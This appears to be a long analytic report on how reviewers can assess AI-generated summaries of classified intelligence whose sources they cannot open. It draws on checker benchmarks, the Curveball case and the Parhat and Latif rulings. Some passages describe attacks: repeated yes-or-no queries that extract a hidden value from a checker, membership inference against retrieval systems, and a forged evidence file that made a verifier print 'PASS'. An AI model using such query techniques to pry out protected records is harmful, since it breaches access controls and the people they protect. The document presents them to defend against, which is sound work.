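### What remains in a 40-claim summary

Take the earlier constructed summary of 40 claims, 3 of which misstate their reports. If a checker has a false-pass rate of *f* and its misses are independent, the expected number of false claims that pass is 3*f*. The chance that at least one passes is

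$$1-(1-f)^3$$

The table uses the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured. They tested the general-purpose model on a sample of 2,992 claims and the other two checkers on the full set.

| Checker | False-pass rate | False claims that pass, of 3 | Chance that at least one passes | Correct claims flagged, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models combined | 22.8% | 0.7 | 54% | 6.7 |
| One inexpensive model | 33.4% | 1.0 | 70% | 4.0 |
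| General-purpose model alone | 20.5% | 0.6 | 50% | 7.5 |

Even with the best of these checkers, the reviewer has about a 50% chance of receiving a summary in which at least one false claim is labeled "supported". The figure that matters to the commander is the roughly 23% chance that the combined checker would pass the missile claim if it were false.

The number of flags is a poor guide to whether a summary contains false claims. The combined checker would flag about nine claims in this summary, two or three of them false, and about seven in a summary with no false claims. A person with access therefore has to read the reports behind the flagged claims. At ten minutes per report, the reader would spend 90 minutes on nine reports and find 2.3 of the 3 false claims on average. With ten reports chosen at random, the reader would spend 100 minutes and find 0.75 on average.

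*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs that verify citations, similarly finds that false alarms outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. Checking with a language model is therefore useful mainly where errors are common or people review the flags.

These figures assume that the benchmark rates apply to intelligence reports, which nobody has shown publicly. They also assume that the checker misses each false claim independently. If the three false claims involved the same kind of mistake, the checker would be more likely to catch all of them or miss all of them.

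Computing time is a small obstacle. HAIMEDA took an average of 16.6 seconds per chapter to check free text on a desktop computer with one high-end graphics card. Rule-based checks are even faster. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a program checked 14 claims against structured data in about 9 millionths of a second. *HALLMARK* reports that checking a citation with a language model costs about a hundred times as much as using rule-based tools, but still only cents. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that an AI agent spent over 20 cents fact-checking an article that had cost about 0.1 cents to write. About two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, which a checker limited to a closed collection would not make.

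An agency with little computing power could use several small models. Hobbs and Hinson cite a study in which ten such models together cost about 1/64 as much as a leading model. They scored about 2.9 percentage points lower on balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of supported claims judged correctly and the share of unsupported claims judged correctly.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the drafting model

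If an agency uses the same model to write and check a summary, the check may repeat the summary's errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models to judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the same model had written it, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 depending on the model.

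Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. This may happen less often with text, where the checker can compare the claim with a written passage.

Switching to another model helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each pass a third of unsupported claims, both will pass about 11% of them when their errors are independent and a third when their errors coincide completely.

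The evidence is mixed on how much different models' errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that inexpensive models built only to choose among fixed answers erred in the same places as ordinary language models. But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. These studies used different tasks and measures of overlap, so an agency would have to test its own pair of models on its own reports.

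Combining different methods may be safer than combining similar models. In *Beyond fabrication*, 51 of the 52 claims that both the rule-based program and Claude accepted were traceable. But together they accepted only about half of the traceable claims, leaving the rest for a person to check.

Better drafting models may make errors harder for a checker to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models often contradict themselves, which gives a checker an easy reason to reject their answers. Stronger models' wrong answers tend to be internally consistent.

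### What a verdict discloses

A checker with wide access could correct a serious weakness of permission-aware retrieval. In the tanker example, a program that searched the compartment could warn the analyst by returning "contradicted", but that result would also reveal that the hidden report exists.

The existence of a record can itself be classified. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Houghton v. NSA* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted that revealing whether the National Security Agency had investigative records on the plaintiff could expose the agency's targets and capabilities. An automated check that returns "not found" can therefore disclose as much as one that returns "supported", because it suggests that the agency knows nothing about the subject.

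Agencies answer some public records requests with a Glomar response, which the National Security Archive defines as a refusal to confirm or deny that the records exist. A checker could respond the same way to claims about protected subjects. It would have to do so for every such claim, even when it held no relevant records, because otherwise each refusal would confirm that a record existed.

As with a human delegate, a series of answers can reveal more than any single one. Suppose the compartmented report gives a missile's range, and the reader knows only that it is a whole number of kilometers from 1 to 1,024. She submits "The range exceeds 512 kilometers", then keeps halving the remaining interval. Ten yes-or-no verdicts identify the exact figure, since *n* such answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. A human delegate would probably notice the pattern by the third question, but a program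 would keep answering unless it had a built-in limit. The limit has to apply to all users' questions combined, because two officers could pool their answers.

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) shows that even natural-sounding questions can reveal whether a retrieval system holds a particular document.

Refusing to check a claim can also leak the answer. Suppose the reader knows that the boat carries one to four missiles and submits "It carries more than three." If the checker refuses only when its answer would reveal the exact number, it will refuse if there are four missiles and answer "contradicted" if there are fewer. The reader can therefore infer from a refusal that there are four.

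The lecture notes *Query Auditing* describe a remedy called simulatable auditing. The program decides whether to refuse without looking at the hidden value, using only the new question and the answers it has already given. Here it would refuse the question regardless of the number, because one possible answer would reveal too much. The reader learns nothing from the refusal, but she loses a harmless answer whenever the number is lower. The notes also mention adding random noise to answers, but a checker that did this would deliberately give some wrong verdicts.

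*Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* proposes a stricter standard for databases, "full deniability", which aims to prevent answers from revealing anything about the protected data. A useful verdict on a hidden report can't meet that standard, because it has to reveal something about the report. Someone with authority over the report therefore has to decide how much the verdicts may reveal, as they would for a tearline.

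### A faithful summary of a false report

A support checker tests whether the source backs a claim, so it will pass an accurate summary of a false report. For example, the Secret Intelligence Service issued a report on Iraqi weapons production that it later withdrew as fabricated. If a model had summarized that report accurately, a perfect checker would have marked every claim in the summary "supported."

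How a checker presents its results can make this worse. HemingwAI shows a "confidence score", the share of claims it could trace to its reference documents. In one example it traced 18 of 22 claims and displayed 81.8%. A reader could easily mistake this for the probability that the answer is true, but an accurate summary of the invented Iraqi report would score 100%.

A program that checks each claim against the whole collection, not just the cited report, may find conflicting evidence. This check would not have caught the Iraqi fabrication if the collection held no other reports on the subject, or only reports from the same intermediary.

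### What fingerprints and secure hardware can prove

The reviewer also has to trust that the checker read the right document. A document fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, can help. It is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and with a modern formula nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same string. The agency that produced report 0417-883 could give readers of the summary the report's fingerprint, and the checker could return the fingerprint of the file it read. If the two match, the duty officer knows, without seeing the report, that the checker loaded the exact version the agency issued.

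A fingerprint can leak information if the text is short and predictable. Someone could compute fingerprints for "The crates held missiles" and "The crates held mines" and see which one matched the original. Adding a secret random string to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this, but then a person who knows the string has to confirm the match for the reviewer.

A checking program can fail to examine a file properly even when the file's fingerprint matches. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a program that checked reported numbers against fingerprinted evidence files. An outside auditor submitted a report that claimed 9,999 results when the evidence held 3. He replaced the contents of one evidence file with only the word "null" and supplied the correct fingerprint for the altered file. The program had nothing to compare, found no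 mismatch and printed "PASS".

After the repair, Hill disabled the program's 112 rejection rules one at a time, and the existing tests did not detect the change for 75 of them. An agency can look for the same fault in a support checker by regularly giving it claims that staff know to be false, including some whose source file is empty.

Secure hardware can prove which program ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip derives a private signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into it. When the enclave starts, the system computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. The chip then signs a report containing the fingerprints and a new number from the user, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The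 user compares the fingerprints with those of the program she agreed to and sends her data only if they all match. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the program and confirm that it produces the expected fingerprint.

This process, called attestation, could help two agencies that do not fully trust each other's software. The agency that holds the reports could confirm that the checker sends out only verdicts, and the reviewer's agency could confirm that the agreed checker produced them. Both agencies would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trask and colleagues warn that a flaw in any layer of the software could break the protection. The benefit is smaller if one agency runs the whole network and its reviewers already trust it.

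Attestation proves only which program produced a verdict. If the agreed checker has a false-pass rate of 23%, attestation does not lower that rate. As Ozturk and Aydiner point out, a record can be complete, signed and verifiable while describing a wrong answer. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, add that a valid signature does not show that the evidence is complete. A checker could return the right fingerprint for a report that supports a claim without having received the report that contradicts the claim.

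### Which designs are in use

The guards and one-way links that would carry the verdicts already operate between classified networks, but the checkers are at an earlier stage. ASRC Federal built HemingwAI to run on isolated military networks, with a small model hosted locally. HemingwAI's published pilot used openly available Army manuals on a government cloud service, and the company's own experts tested it. GauntletScore is a commercial product, but the tested version depends on models hosted by outside companies, so it could not run on an isolated network.

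Attested hardware is commercially available, and Trask and colleagues used it in a live trial. Google DeepMind supplied the private model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the industry group MLCommons supplied secret test questions. The test ran inside an enclave on Google's cloud, and only the overall scores left the enclave. The team ran a second trial with Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither trial involved classified reports or a support checker.

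Li and Xia present a conceptual design but no prototype. Ozturk and Aydiner have built parts of their system but have not yet run their proposed test of whether the system keeps restricted material within its boundary. None of these publications describes an intelligence agency sending automated verdicts to reviewers who cannot open the reports.

HAIMEDA comes closest to everyday use with confidential files, although its only evaluator was the expert witness it was built for. He completed three assessments with the system and three without it. His total working time fell by 30%, but the final review took twice as long.

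## Assessing a claim when no one in the review can see its source

If the duty officer's colleague is away and no program on the Top Secret network can compare the missile claim with its source, nobody in the review can learn what the compartmented report contains. The duty officer can still look for contradictions in the summary, compare the claim with what she already knows, ask the model again, and search for other reports on the subject. These checks can expose some false claims, but they can't show that a claim is faithful to the source report, because none of them involves reading it.

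### Contradictions and implausible claims

Contradictions are the quickest to find. If one paragraph of a summary has the boat leaving on May 3 and another has the crew loading it on May 4, at least one date is wrong, although the reviewer can't tell which. She can also check whether the quantities add up and whether the boat could have covered the stated distance in the stated time.

Before the Iraq war, checking a date against a calendar would have exposed a forgery. American intelligence agencies had reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium, and in October 2002 the US embassy in Rome received documents that supposedly recorded the deal. The Silberman-Robb commission, a presidential commission that later investigated the prewar intelligence, found that the agencies had failed to examine the documents properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency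 received copies, its staff immediately recognized them as forgeries. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

Summarizing can remove such clues. "Officials met in July 2000" is a fair summary of the forged sentence, but it omits the weekday that revealed the forgery. A model's own mistakes can also be hard to catch this way, since *Variation in Verification* found that stronger models' wrong answers tend to be internally consistent.

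A reviewer can use her own knowledge to spot a claim that is consistent but implausible. If she knows that boats of this class have no missile launcher, she has good reason to ask whether the missiles were cargo or were reported by mistake. But she should not treat a claim as better supported because she expected it. Her expectation was already part of her estimate before she read the summary, so treating the match as new evidence would count that expectation twice.

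### Asking the model again

On the Secret network, permission-aware retrieval would keep the compartmented report out of the model's input. If the duty officer repeated the question there, the new summary would probably omit the missiles, but only because of her permissions. Testing the original answer requires rerunning the question on the service that produced it, with the access that service originally had.

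Rewording a question can change which passages the retrieval system finds. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) warn in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that retrieval can add this inconsistency even while reducing errors overall. If the answer changes when the question is reworded, the reviewer should therefore find out whether the passages changed too.

Suppose the model receives the same passages ten times and writes "missiles" in six runs and "torpedoes" in four. The reviewer learns that the passages may be ambiguous or may not name the weapon. If the model writes "missiles" all ten times, she learns only that it is consistent. It may have misread the report the same way each time, and even a correct reading wouldn't show whether the source told the truth.

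Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well repeated sampling finds errors. They put trivia and science questions to four small open models and called an error self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 further samples. One detection method groups the sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. Its score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A second method, asking the model whether its own answer was true, scored 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent errors.

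Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for newer models, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that frontier models from two families were often consistent in their wrong answers to financial questions. The researchers varied the questions in ten ways and scored how consistent each answer was. Of all the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and 77.7% of those were identical in every variant, which means nearly half of all the wrong answers never changed.

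Suppose a reviewer has 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and discards every claim that changes when the model answers again. If all 80 true claims stay the same and 60% of the false ones do too, she keeps 80 true claims and 12 false ones. The share of false claims falls from 20% to 13%. This example favors the method, because true claims can change as well. Ganesh and colleagues found that changing the prompt format altered the answers to more than half of a set of medical questions, while overall accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point.

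In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after allowing for the models' scores on standard tests.

Checking a claim with a different model is a better test than running the same model again, provided that the second model receives the same passages. Without them, it can judge only whether the claim is plausible. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The studies of automated checkers described earlier found more overlap between some models, so an agency can't assume that its own pair will overlap this little.

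### Asking how confident the model is

The reviewer could also ask the model how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives 80% as its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines a calibration gap:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *pᵢ* is the model's confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A positive gap means the model is overconfident.

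In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was about 98%, and it was right about 82% of the time. If a summary of 40 claims followed the same pattern, a reader who trusted the stated confidence would expect about one false claim, but about seven would be false. Almost all of the model's confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so they were little help in choosing which answers to check. Fable 5's ratings were spread more widely. It was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident in a version with buried evidence.

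How closely confidence matches accuracy varies widely between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and measured the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy. It was 12 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but usually 70 to 90 for some other models. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point. Claude Opus 4.5 was relatively well calibrated but right only 41% of the time, so good calibration does not mean that most answers are right.

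These tests used questions with known answers, not summaries of intelligence reports. An agency would have to measure a model's calibration on the agency's own reports before reviewers could use the figures.

### What corroboration adds

A second report can bring new evidence, which repeating a question to the same model cannot. How much it adds depends on how likely the report would be if the claim were false. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

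$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

Suppose the duty officer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a boat like this one is carrying anti-ship missiles. A report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent report of equal strength raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%.

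If 20 of 100 boats carry missiles, and a source reports missiles on 80% of the armed boats and 20% of the unarmed ones, 16 of its reports will be correct and 16 will be false. A second source that is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would also report missiles on about 13 of those 16 armed boats but only about 3 of the 16 unarmed ones. But if the second report comes from the same source and only repeats the first, it will appear for all 32 boats, and the chance that a reported boat is armed will stay at 50%.

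Often the reader doesn't know which situation applies. The table gives her estimate after both reports, with the same rates as above, if there is some chance that the second only repeats the first:

| Chance that the second report is a repeat | Estimate after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

The estimate falls quickly because a repeat can appear whether or not the claim is true, while an independent report of missiles is unlikely if there are none. If there is an even chance that the second report is a repeat, it adds 10 points instead of 30.

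The other report also has to bear on the part of the claim that is in doubt. The newspaper item confirms that the patrol boat sailed, and the observer confirms that the crew loaded long crates. Suppose crews load such crates before 80% of voyages with missiles and 40% of voyages without them. The observer's report would then raise a 20% estimate that the boat carried missiles to only 33%.

### How a summary hides a shared origin

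Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm one another but come from one source. Suppose an American agency and an allied service each report that a boat is carrying missiles, and neither knows that the other got its information from the same dockworker. A model that merges the two reports might write that "multiple reports indicate" that the boat is carrying missiles. The sentence is faithful to the reports, but a reader would probably take it as corroboration.

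The original reports may contain clues to their shared origin, such as the same unusual phrase or wrong date, but a model can remove those clues when it paraphrases. The search software can add to the problem by retrieving these reports together, since reports with nearly the same wording tend to match a question about equally well. Source descriptors could reveal the overlap, but two agencies may describe the same person differently.

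A better model would not detect that the reports share a source if nothing in them shows it. Staff with access to both agencies' source files would have to compare the files. The reviewer can ask those staff for a yes-or-no answer on whether the reports come from the same person.

### Curveball

Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Largely because of him, an American intelligence estimate in October 2002 concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had such weapons.

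The German intelligence service handled Curveball and refused to give American agencies direct access to him, claiming that he would not speak to Americans. According to the National Security Archive, the Germans would not certify his information or give the CIA the original transcripts of their interviews, and only one American had ever met him. That official noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.

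The DIA office that distributed the reports considered itself only a conduit and left it to analysts to judge whether he was credible. The analysts had the reports but not the man, so they looked for signs that his story could be true. In December 2002, after CIA officers had argued about him, an aide to the agency's deputy director drafted a memo listing the reasons to believe him:

| What the memo cited | What it could show |
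|---|---|
| His reporting was detailed and technical | He understood the technology |
| Technical intelligence confirmed that facilities he described existed | He knew about the sites, not necessarily what happened inside |
| UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents on "mobile fermentation" | Iraqis had discussed the idea |
| American contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked | Such a laboratory was possible |
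| Another émigré had reported a mobile facility filling munitions | One other person made a similar claim |

Most of this evidence would have been nearly as likely if a knowledgeable engineer had made the story up. A CIA official who doubted him argued at the time that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to one of the places he described. She added that some of his knowledge could have come from public sources. The other émigré, who had supplied a single report, apparently withdrew his account in October 2003.

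Analysts also explained away evidence against his story. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. But the wall should have lowered their confidence in his story if a clear route would have raised it.

Readers of the October 2002 estimate had little chance of noticing how much its claim about mobile laboratories depended on one man, Curveball. The estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", but the other three had provided one report each, and the DIA had already declared one of them, an exile group's source, a fabricator. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his claims were technically plausible. *Information sharing*, a chapter of the Silberman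 and Robb commission's 2005 report, adds that early doubts about him did not reach most analysts.

A reader who mistook his reports for independent evidence would have been badly misled. Ten independent reports of the strength used in the patrol-boat calculation would raise a 20% estimate to more than 99.99%. The CIA declared his reporting a fabrication in May 2004, after investigators in Iraq found no sign of the mobile laboratories.

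### Repeated assertions in Parhat v. Gates

American judges have had to decide how much to rely on intelligence documents without being able to see the reporting behind them. Huzaifa Parhat, a member of China's Uighur minority, was a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. In 2004 a military tribunal classified him as an enemy combatant because of his supposed ties to a Uighur group that it associated with al Qaeda and the Taliban. The tribunal's evidence about the group came mainly from four classified documents produced by the State and Defense Departments.

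In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), three federal appeals judges on the D.C. Circuit rejected the tribunal's decision. They had read the four documents, which described events as having "reportedly" happened but almost never identified who had reported them. The government argued that several assertions were reliable because they appeared in at least three documents. The judges rejected this argument, comparing it to the line "What I tell you three times is true" from Lewis Carroll's poem *The Hunting of the Snark*.

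They noticed that many of the assertions had identical wording, which suggested that later documents had copied earlier ones. Parhat had also argued credibly that some of the information came from the Chinese government, which had reasons to portray Uighurs as terrorists. In the patrol-boat calculation, a reader who counted three such documents as independent would reach 94%, while a reader who knew they shared one source would stay at 50%.

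The government also argued that the departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. The judges thought the government came close to saying that "whatever the government says must be treated as true". The tribunal had been able to compare two statements in the documents with outside information and had found reason to doubt both.

The court accepted that the government might protect a sensitive source by showing material only to the court, or by providing a less classified summary instead of the original reports, as long as the judges could still assess the reliability of the evidence. It ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing.

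*Parhat* concerned a limited form of review that Congress had created in 2005. Wittes, Chesney and Reynolds (2011) write in *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* that lower-court judges nevertheless took it as a reason to examine reliability closely in later detainee cases, although the judges continued to disagree about which secondhand evidence was reliable.

### Accurate recording in Latif v. Obama

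Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, was captured near the Afghan border in late 2001. The main evidence against him was an American report summarizing an interview in which he supposedly admitted that the Taliban had trained him and sent him to the front. Latif said that the interviewers had misunderstood him or attributed another man's words to him, and that he had traveled to get treatment for a head injury. A district judge found the report too unreliable to justify holding him.

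In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision by two votes to one. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that courts should apply a "presumption of regularity" to such reports, meaning they should assume officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. She applied this presumption only to how officials record a source's statement. A court should assume that the report correctly identifies the source and summarizes the statement, but not that the statement is true. In the terms used for model claims, Brown presumed that the report was faithful. All three judges agreed that if the summary was accurate, Latif's detention was lawful.

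Brown thought the report differed from the documents in *Parhat* because it summarized an interview with an identified person and contained a story that a court could test against other evidence. She considered its errors minor. For example, it mentioned treatment for a hand injury when Latif's medical records described a head injury, and a note-taker could easily have confused the two words. She doubted that similar slips could have produced a detailed account of joining the Taliban. The government also said it had since found the interview notes and that they confirmed the report. The court sent the case back to the district judge to assess Latif's credibility.

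Judge David Tatel dissented. He agreed that courts can presume tax receipts and court records are accurate, because the processes that produce them are generally reliable and often familiar. But he wrote that the report in this case was the product of "a clandestine method that we know almost nothing about". It had passed through translation and note-taking in wartime, and the government had blacked out much of it. He thought that one known error made others more likely.

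Tatel compared the process to the children's game of telephone, in which a phrase changes as players whisper it from one to the next. Latif said he had stayed at an Islamic center run by an imam named Abdul Fadel, but according to the report, he had served under a Taliban commander named Abu Fazl. Brown replied that a good game of telephone needs more than four players. But Tatel could cite an earlier case in which a typing error led the government to insist for more than three years that a detainee had operated an anti-aircraft weapon.

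### How far the rulings apply to a model's text

Both rulings concern documents written by people and used to justify imprisonment, so they do not bind an agency deciding whether to trust a model's summary. The reasoning in both is still relevant, but more so in one than in the other.

The reasoning in *Parhat* applies almost unchanged. Repeating an unsourced assertion adds no evidence for it, whether a person or a model does the repeating. Readers may have more trouble noticing the repetition in model summaries, because a model can reword the assertion each time. The judges might not have suspected copying if the documents had used different words. They also worried that report writers might have turned speculation into certainty as they repeated it, which a model does if it drops the word "reportedly".

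Brown's presumption is harder to apply to a model's summary. She relied on respect between branches of government and on officials' strong incentive to record intelligence accurately. A model holds no office and has no comparable duty, so a reader has no similar reason to assume that its summary is accurate. The presumption might cover an official who checked the summary against the sources before approving it, but a signature alone would be weak evidence that the official had done so, as the FBI's Woods Files showed.

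A model also adds a step to the chain of retelling that Tatel described, and the analyst in the Chinese ship case used AI twice. Suppose an interpreter, an interviewer, a note-taker and a report writer each pass on a statement accurately 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The statement then reaches the report intact about 81% of the time. If an equally accurate model then summarizes the report, the figure falls to about 77%.

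An agency can partly answer Tatel's objection in the case of a model by testing it. Staff with access could compare thousands of the model's claims with their source reports and measure how often they match. If the error rate was low for a particular kind of report, reviewers would have a reason to presume that similar claims were faithful to their sources, though not that they were true. Reviewers at another agency or in an allied navy would need to see those results too. Otherwise they would know as little about the model's reliability as Tatel knew about the interview report's.

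## Recording what was not checked and correcting it later

A reviewer who runs out of time or access can still record for the next reader which claims she could not check. Without that record, the commander may assume she checked everything. The record also helps if an agency later withdraws a source report and staff need to find the sentences that depended on it.

### A label for each claim

The simplest record is a status label on each claim. "Source opened" means a reviewer read the source report and found that it supports the claim. "Confirmed by a delegate" means someone with access did this on the reviewer's behalf. "Passed by an automated check" means a program found support in the source. "Corroborated only" means nobody compared the claim with its source, but another report supports it. Every other claim is labelled "unchecked".

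The table shows a constructed summary about the patrol boat, after the duty officer's colleague has sent his answer.

| Claim | Label | What the commander could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| The boat left port on May 3 | Source opened | Use the date to estimate how far the boat could have gone |
| It was probably carrying anti-ship missiles | Confirmed by a delegate | Move the ship out of range, but not fire on the boat because of this claim alone |
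| Its crew practiced firing the missiles in April | Passed by an automated check | Assume for safety that the crew can fire them; have a person read the report before using the claim to justify an attack |
| A second boat is preparing to sail | Corroborated only | Send an aircraft to look at the port |
| The first boat has orders to attack foreign warships | Unchecked | Put the ship on alert and request an urgent check, but not treat the orders as established |

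The first three labels concern whether a claim is faithful to its source, and corroboration concerns whether it is true, so the labels do not form a scale from false to true. A claim marked "source opened" is still false if the newspaper printed the wrong date, and the second boat may be preparing to sail even if the model misread the report it cited. One claim can therefore have two labels, and the commander still needs the source descriptors.

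The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that moving the ship does 1 unit of harm and that staying within range of a boat armed with missiles does 50 on average. Moving is worthwhile if the chance that the boat has missiles is above 2%. If firing on a harmless boat would do nine times as much harm as firing on an armed one would do good, the commander should fire only if that chance is above 90%. The same missile claim with the same label could therefore justify moving the ship but not firing.

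Each label should include the same details as a delegate's record, plus the version of the source report and the person or program responsible. For an unchecked claim, the reviewer should also give the reason, because the commander may be able to fix "no time" by waiting an hour, while "no access" requires a delegate or a permission. If a claim depends on several reports, its label should reflect the weakest check. If a delegate answers "contradicted", the reviewer should correct the claim or pass on that answer, because labeling the claim "unchecked" would hide a warning.

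### Confidence statements and notices about AI

A status label records what reviewers did, while a confidence statement describes how well the evidence supports a judgment. ODNI's *ICD 203* lets analysts base their confidence on the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument and their understanding of the topic. It also tells them to note causes of uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and to explain how these affect the analysis. A source report that no reviewer could open seems to be such a gap.

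According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, American agencies generally use three levels of confidence (high, moderate and low) but disagree about the criteria. All the organizations in the paper gave most weight to the quality of the sourcing. Some also considered the assumptions involved, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. By these criteria, an analyst would have trouble justifying high confidence in a judgment that rests on one unchecked claim. The label "source opened" does not justify high confidence either, since the report may show that the source is poor.

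The paper adds that senior readers were confused when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. A status label in the same sentence would make this worse, so it is better to separate them:

- **Judgment:** The boat was probably carrying anti-ship missiles.
- **Confidence:** Moderate, because the missile detail comes from one source with an accurate record.
- **Status:** Confirmed by a delegate.

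Later summaries also have to keep these qualifications. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* describes a fault called "layering" in the prewar intelligence on Iraq, in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainties. A model could also omit uncertainties when it condenses a labeled summary. Software should therefore copy the labels along with the claims instead of relying on the model to reproduce them.

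ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires a notice, which can be a watermark, for AI-influenced data. An agency can omit the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent its use. An allied officer who sees no watermark therefore cannot conclude that a person wrote the text. Most of the directive also does not apply to free public AI tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

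The labels show which claims someone checked, which the notice does not do even when it appears. Most labels do not mention AI, so an agency that has to conceal a model's role could still mark a claim "unchecked", though it might have to replace "passed by an automated check" with something vaguer. If any label would disclose too much, "status withheld" is more honest than a false "unchecked".

### Urgent products and source records

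ODNI's Directive 206 gives agencies up to 30 days to add full sourcing to a product issued during a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, though they must finish sooner if feasible. The duty officer's commander, who has four hours, could act weeks before the agency adds the endnotes. An agency can also request an exemption for a whole type of product if mission-critical circumstances would consistently prevent compliance.

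The 30-day rule requires the agency to add sourcing but not to check the claims against it. A reissued summary could therefore have a correct endnote on a sentence that distorts the source. Staff could use the 30 days to read reports they had no chance to read earlier, and then update the labels. The new version should list every claim whose wording or status has changed, since few readers will compare two versions line by line. Thirty days will not always be enough, because a dispute over access under Directive 501 can take 40 business days to reach the Director.

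Correcting a product later also requires records of what went into it. Agencies must keep the fully sourced version as the document of record, along with any downgraded, sanitized or tearline versions. Keeping all of these helps staff find every version that contained a bad claim. Agencies must also keep records of chat transcripts, phone calls and changing web pages for at least one year. If a product's judgments apply to a stated period, the agency must keep the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

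A one-year retention period can be too short. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) notified Congress about one fabricated source in January 2004, 22 months after the DIA had issued his report. Curveball's first reports were four years old when the agencies recalled them. The retention rule covers cited sources, but a model may also have used passages that it did not cite. An agency should therefore keep the log of a model's inputs for as long as anyone might still use the summary.

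### How a recall notice should travel

Suppose that on May 20 Agency A learns that the cargo papers behind report 0417-883 were fake, and withdraws the report. A recall notice tells recipients about the withdrawal, and it has to reach people who have never seen the report itself. In this constructed case, the steps would be:

1. Agency A attaches the notice to the report, its tearline and the approved Secret wording, and sends it to everyone who received any of them.
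2. Staff on each network remove the report's passages from the search index or mark them as withdrawn, so that models stop using them.
3. Staff search the input logs for every summary whose model received one of those passages, and warn the readers of those summaries.
4. They look for briefings and other products built on those summaries, warn their readers too, and continue until they find no more.
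5. The office responsible for each product decides whether the claim can stand without the withdrawn report.

The main remaining evidence for the missile claim would be the observer's report of long crates, which raised the estimate only from 20% to 33% in the earlier calculation. The label "confirmed by a delegate" would still be accurate, because the colleague compared the claim with the report correctly, but the claim would also need the label "source withdrawn".

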